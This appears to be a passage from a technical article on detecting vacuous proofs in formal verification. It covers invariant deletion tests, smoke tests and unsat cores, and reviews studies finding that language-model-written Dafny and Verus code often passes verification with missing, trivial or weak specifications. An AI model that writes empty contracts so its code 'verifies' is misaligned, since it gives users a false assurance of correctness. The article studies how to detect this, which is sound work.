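Deleting a conjunct from a valid invariant cannot break initiation, because the remaining conjuncts were already true on entry. It can break consecution, so rechecking sufficiency is not enough. Suppose the loop's postcondition were only s ≥ 0, with the invariant "i ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0". If we delete i ≥ 0, sufficiency still holds because the remaining conjunct is identical to the postcondition. But the verifier can no longer show that s stays non-negative, since one iteration from i = −5 and s = 2 gives s = −3. The conjunct i ≥ 0 does not directly help prove the postcondition, but it is needed to show that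 each iteration preserves s ≥ 0.

Such support can also make useless conjuncts look necessary. Suppose the loop also swaps two other variables, a and b, which both start at 0, and a model adds "a = 0 and b = 0" to the good invariant, although neither conjunct concerns the sum. Deleting a = 0 makes consecution fail for b = 0, because b takes its next value from a, and deleting b = 0 causes the same problem for a = 0. The test should therefore also delete any conjuncts that a deletion leaves without support, then check whether the postcondition still follows. In this example it does, so both conjuncts were unnecessary. In the example with s ≥ 0, the extra step removes everything and the postcondition no longer follows, so i ≥ 0 was needed.

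This extra step is essentially Houdini, an older algorithm that starts with many candidate conjuncts and discards those it cannot prove until it can prove all the rest together. Loopy, an early system for model-written invariants, used a version of it to remove false conjuncts. The deletion test uses it to find true conjuncts that the proof does not need.

If an invariant contains two equivalent conjuncts, such as s = i(i−1)/2 and 2s = i(i−1), a tool can delete either one but not both. It should therefore make each successful deletion permanent before trying the next. Which of the two it keeps depends on the order in which it tries them.

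These results are harder to interpret than those of a hardware vacuity check. When the strengthened version of a hardware property fails, the model checker returns a real execution that an engineer can inspect. By contrast, the state with n = 3 and i = 5 never occurs in the loop and shows only what the weakened invariant would allow. A deletion may also appear to fail only because the solver missed an existing proof.

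An unnecessary conjunct may even be worth keeping. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives a similar loop in Dafny that adds the numbers from 1 to n, with the invariants 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = i(i+1)/2. The lower bound on i is logically unnecessary, but s has the type "natural number", so Dafny must also show that it never becomes negative. This is immediate if i is at least 0. Without the bound, the solver has to prove that i(i+1)/2 is non-negative for every integer i.

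### When a failed proof exposes a weak invariant

If a model writes a loop invariant to prove a stated postcondition, the proof fails when the invariant is too weak, so no vacuity test is needed to catch it. For example, the invariant i ≥ 0 may hold throughout a loop, but the verifier cannot derive s = n(n−1)/2 from it when the loop ends. In this respect, invariants are safer than hardware assertions, which can pass even when they are weak.

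This protection disappears if nobody states a postcondition, for example because the model is only documenting the code. The verifier then checks only initiation and consecution, and the invariant "true" passes both. A weak postcondition has a similar effect. The postcondition i ≥ n follows from the exit condition alone, so any valid invariant is enough to prove it. With the postcondition s ≥ 0, the invariant "i ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0" succeeds and also passes the deletion test, since both conjuncts are necessary. The fault is then in the postcondition, and testing the invariant against that postcondition cannot reveal it.

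The same distinction matters when researchers select invariants as training data. Pinto and colleagues exclude the constants "true" and "false" as degenerate, and they strip out tautological clauses such as n ≤ n. These filters would not exclude i ≥ 0, but their usefulness requirement does, because an invariant must make the target provable and reduce the verification time. They take invariants from the output of UAutomizer, a verifier that generates its own invariants, and have a language model simplify them. For the earlier loop with x and y, UAutomizer's invariant lists 21 alternative cases in 603 characters. The simplified version, 5x + 3y = 300, halved the verification time. Training on the simplified invariants nearly doubled the share of correct invariants from two small Qwen3 models, while training on UAutomizer's unedited output did not reliably help and sometimes made models worse.

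### What model-written invariants contribute

The first evaluation of language models on writing loop invariants, in 2023, compared their invariants with those the tool Daikon inferred from test runs. It did not check whether the invariants proved anything. Later systems such as Loopy and Lemur added a verifier, and recent studies also measure whether an invariant is strong enough to prove the desired property.

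*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 866 C programs from a software verification competition. A model proposes one invariant per program, and UAutomizer checks in parallel whether the invariant is true and whether assuming it proves the program's final assertion. In one example the assertion is x ≠ 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't help prove this. The invariant "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is divisible by 7.

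They report how many invariants UAutomizer verified, and how many programs the combination solved that UAutomizer could not solve alone in the same time:

| Model | Verified invariants, of 866 | Extra programs solved in 60 seconds | Extra programs solved in 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |

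The 689 invariants that make up the gap between 710 and 21 are not necessarily trivial. UAutomizer can already solve many of these programs by itself, and a strong invariant for one of those adds nothing to the last two columns. But the table shows that the number of verified invariants is a poor measure of how much they extend what the verifier can prove.

The models can also help with hard programs. On a set from the Lemur project, UAutomizer alone solved no programs in ten minutes. With GPT-5.2, Wei and colleagues' system solved 24 and Lemur solved 20.

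They also examined 50 cases by hand, sampled from runs in which the three best models' invariants led to a timeout:

| Invariant | Cases |
|---|---|
| Identical to the assertion | 19 |
| Nearly identical to the assertion | 4 |
| Trivial, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| Incorrect | 7 |
| Strong, but verification still timed out | 5 |
| Correct, but the program's assertion was wrong | 6 |

Like i ≥ 0, the trivial invariants are easy to prove but don't help prove the assertion. An invariant that copies the assertion implies it immediately, but proving that invariant is as hard as the original problem. These two faults account for 32 of the 50 cases. The sample contains only timeouts, so this share is not an estimate for all model-written invariants.

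Two less detailed studies are consistent with this. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that reasoning models combined with a solver succeeded on every problem in Code2Inv, an older benchmark. An invariant must meet all three conditions to count as a success there, so trivial invariants cannot inflate the result. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) found that models often need many attempts to produce a correct invariant. If the postcondition is worth proving, the extra attempts take time but do not make the proof less reliable, because the verifier rejects bad invariants.

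### Contradictory preconditions and loops that never run

A verifier can also accept a strong invariant because the preconditions contradict each other. Suppose a model turns two incompatible sentences into the preconditions n ≥ 0 and n < 0. No caller can satisfy both, so initiation holds for any invariant. If the invariant is "false", consecution and sufficiency hold too, and the proof succeeds for any postcondition.

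In a tool such as Dafny, the model doesn't need to write "false", because an invariant such as s = 17 would verify. Dafny retains facts about variables that the loop does not change, including n, so it can also use the contradiction when it checks the loop body and the exit.

A satisfiable precondition can still prevent the loop body from running. With n = 0 as the precondition and i ≥ 0 in the invariant, the guard i < n can never hold, so consecution is trivial. The verifier will then accept any further conjunct that is true on entry, such as s = 0, whatever the body does. The proof would still succeed if the body subtracted i instead of adding it.

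Program verifiers detect both faults with smoke tests. The tool inserts `assert false` at some point in the program and tries to prove it. The proof should fail, because false does not hold in any state. If it succeeds, no execution that meets the specification can reach that point. Certora's vacuity check works the same way at the end of a rule.

With the contradictory preconditions, `assert false` is provable anywhere in the method. With n = 0, a caller can pass 0 and the method will return, so `assert false` is not provable at the start or the end. It reveals the fault only when placed inside the loop body.

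Boogie, the intermediate language Dafny translates programs into, has had a smoke test as an option. Debian's *boogie(1)* manual page describes it as inserting `assert false` "in some places" and trying to prove it. Frama-C, which verifies C programs annotated in the specification language ACSL, generates smoke tests automatically. Blanchard and colleagues (2024) explain in *No Smoke without Fire* that overly strong requirements can silently remove large parts of a program from the proof. They found the idea of smoke tests simple but had to optimise it before it worked on larger programs. OCaml's *package frama-c* documentation for version 32 also lists a check for statements already annotated as dead code, presumably so that the tool can treat intentionally unreachable code differently.

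A second method uses unsatisfiable cores. A verifier proves a goal by having the solver show that the assumptions contradict the negated goal. If the core of that contradiction doesn't include the negated goal, the assumptions contradict each other, and the verifier would have accepted any other goal.

In a 2023 post, the Dafny project introduced warnings based on proof dependencies. One, `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, reports proofs that succeed because of a contradiction. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) describes the theory behind such warnings and identifies three kinds of gap: contradictory assumptions or branches, redundant parts of the specification, and code that the specification does not constrain.

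The cores can also replace some of the deletion tests if the tool traces dependencies back from the postcondition. Suppose we add i ≥ 0 to the good invariant for the sum. The proof that i ≥ 0 survives an iteration depends on i ≥ 0 being true before it, so the conjunct appears in at least one core. A tool that counted every conjunct in a core as used would keep it. Tracing back from the postcondition, and following only what its proof depends on, never reaches i ≥ 0.

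Unconstrained code can be a sign of a weak postcondition. For example, with the postcondition i = n and the invariant i ≤ n, no proof needs the line that updates s, so anyone could change that line without causing a failure. But a postcondition can be weak even when the proof uses every assignment in the program. This is the case with s ≥ 0, which would still hold if someone replaced the entire program with "s := 0".

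### Contracts without a postcondition

A model that writes the contract as well as the code can avoid difficult proofs. In Dafny, omitting a method's `ensures` clause is equivalent to giving it the postcondition `true`. Dafny still checks that the code terminates and avoids errors such as reading past the end of an array, but it does not check the result.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in an existing method for producing verified Python programs by way of Dafny. They reproduced it with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three benchmarks:

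| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted samples with any postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% |

On HumanEval, 92.6% of the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. But for about 19 out of 20 accepted programs, Dafny had proved nothing about the result.

The prompt encouraged this, so it is not a general rate for the model. The prompt's example, copied from the original method, is a Dafny method without a postcondition, and the model followed it. The example's tests are `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The result is a reason to be wary of reporting Dafny's acceptance rate by itself, but it is little evidence of what Claude would write if asked for a complete contract.

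Vempaty and colleagues also report that in 1.9% of accepted HumanEval samples, the postcondition refers to a separately defined specification. This is a weaker measure of vacuity because, as they point out, a meaningful postcondition written directly in the method fails the check, while a named predicate that is always true passes it.

Their own system requires such a reference, and many of its contracts still accept incorrect programs. Of 1,080 fully verified programs for one Rust benchmark, 11.5% failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of 1,545 programs for another. Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or from faulty tests, but an overly weak specification would have the same effect.

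### Trivial contracts and weak ones

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply vacuity detection directly to contracts. They collected 13,716 outputs for Verus, a verifier for Rust, from four generation systems and five models. In their triviality check, they try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. They also run the contract on correct and incorrect examples, and compare it with a reference contract by checking implications in both directions. The table gives the results for the 7,081 outputs that Verus accepted and that contained the required function.

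| Check | Contracts flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition always false or postcondition always true | 104 | 1.5% |
| At least one example judged wrongly | 1,672 | 23.6% |
| At least one implication with the reference not proved | 3,765 | 53.2% |
| Any of the three | 3,790 | 53.5% |

Completely trivial contracts were rare, although AutoVerus produced them much more often than average. When both systems used GPT-4o, Verus accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's outputs and 73.4% of StarVerus's. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus contracts failed the check for always-true postconditions, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. Ranking the two systems by acceptance alone would have put AutoVerus first, even though more of its contracts were trivial.

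The 53.2% in the third row does not measure how many contracts are weak, because a missing proof does not show that two contracts differ, and if they do differ, the generated one may be stronger. Of the 3,765 contracts, Verus proved 1,599 at least as strong as the reference and only 599 no stronger than it.

Some of the references were too weak. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious ones for review and judged 36 to be probably defective, 20 of them because a guarantee was missing. One reference, for a function that returns the smallest element of an array, did not require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts for that task included this requirement, and after the team added it to the reference, 10 of them were equivalent to the reference. Faults like these carry over to any comparison with a reference. The "spec superiority rate" in *Re:Form*, the share of generated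 specifications at least as strong as a reference, has the same problem because Claude wrote the references.

A contract can be checked for weakness without a reference. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same permitted input, and strong if it always allows exactly one. For example, a second program, "s := 0", and the input n = 3 are enough to show that the postcondition s ≥ 0 is weak. Dafny accepts both programs, but the original returns 3 and the other returns 0. To find such programs, their tool makes small changes to the original code, as in mutation testing, and keeps the versions that still verify. It then runs them to find an input where the results differ, which excludes changes that don't affect the program's behaviour.

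To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a method that calls the original twice with the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks a call using only the called method's contract, not its code, so it can prove the assertion from the postcondition s = n(n−1)/2 but not from s ≥ 0. The tool also runs a smoke test on this proof, since a contradictory precondition would make any specification look strong. Silva and colleagues caution that the solver may miss a contradiction.

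They applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and 3,323 of the specifications were weak. The benchmark that supplied most of them includes specifications that a model had written to be weak, so this is not a natural rate. The specifications with the label "strong" are more informative:

| Benchmark | Who assigned the labels | Labelled strong | Proved weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench, files with one method | assigned by generation step | 359 | 252 (70%) |
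| Dafny-Synthesis | people | 185 | 19 (10%) |

In VeriEquivBench, a model first wrote a "strong" specification for each task and then a "weak" one, and nobody checked the labels afterwards. One "strong" specification, for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Replacing the whole method body with default values in this way exposed 69% of the 431 weak specifications in a random sample.

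*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a check that takes less work and uses test cases. The verifier tries to prove the expected result of each test from the contract alone. For the sum, a test might call the method with n = 3 and assert that the result is 3. Dafny can prove this from s = n(n−1)/2 but not from s ≥ 0, so the failed proof shows that the second postcondition is too weak, even though the program returns the right answer.

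Weakness in Silva and colleagues' sense isn't always a fault. A method that returns the position of some matching element in a list may properly allow several answers. A strong specification can also be wrong. Writing s = n(n+1)/2 for the sum from 0 to n − 1 permits exactly one result for each n, and a loop that adds one number too many will satisfy it. Silva and colleagues found a specification in Dafny-Synthesis that likewise allowed only one behaviour, but not the one in the task description.
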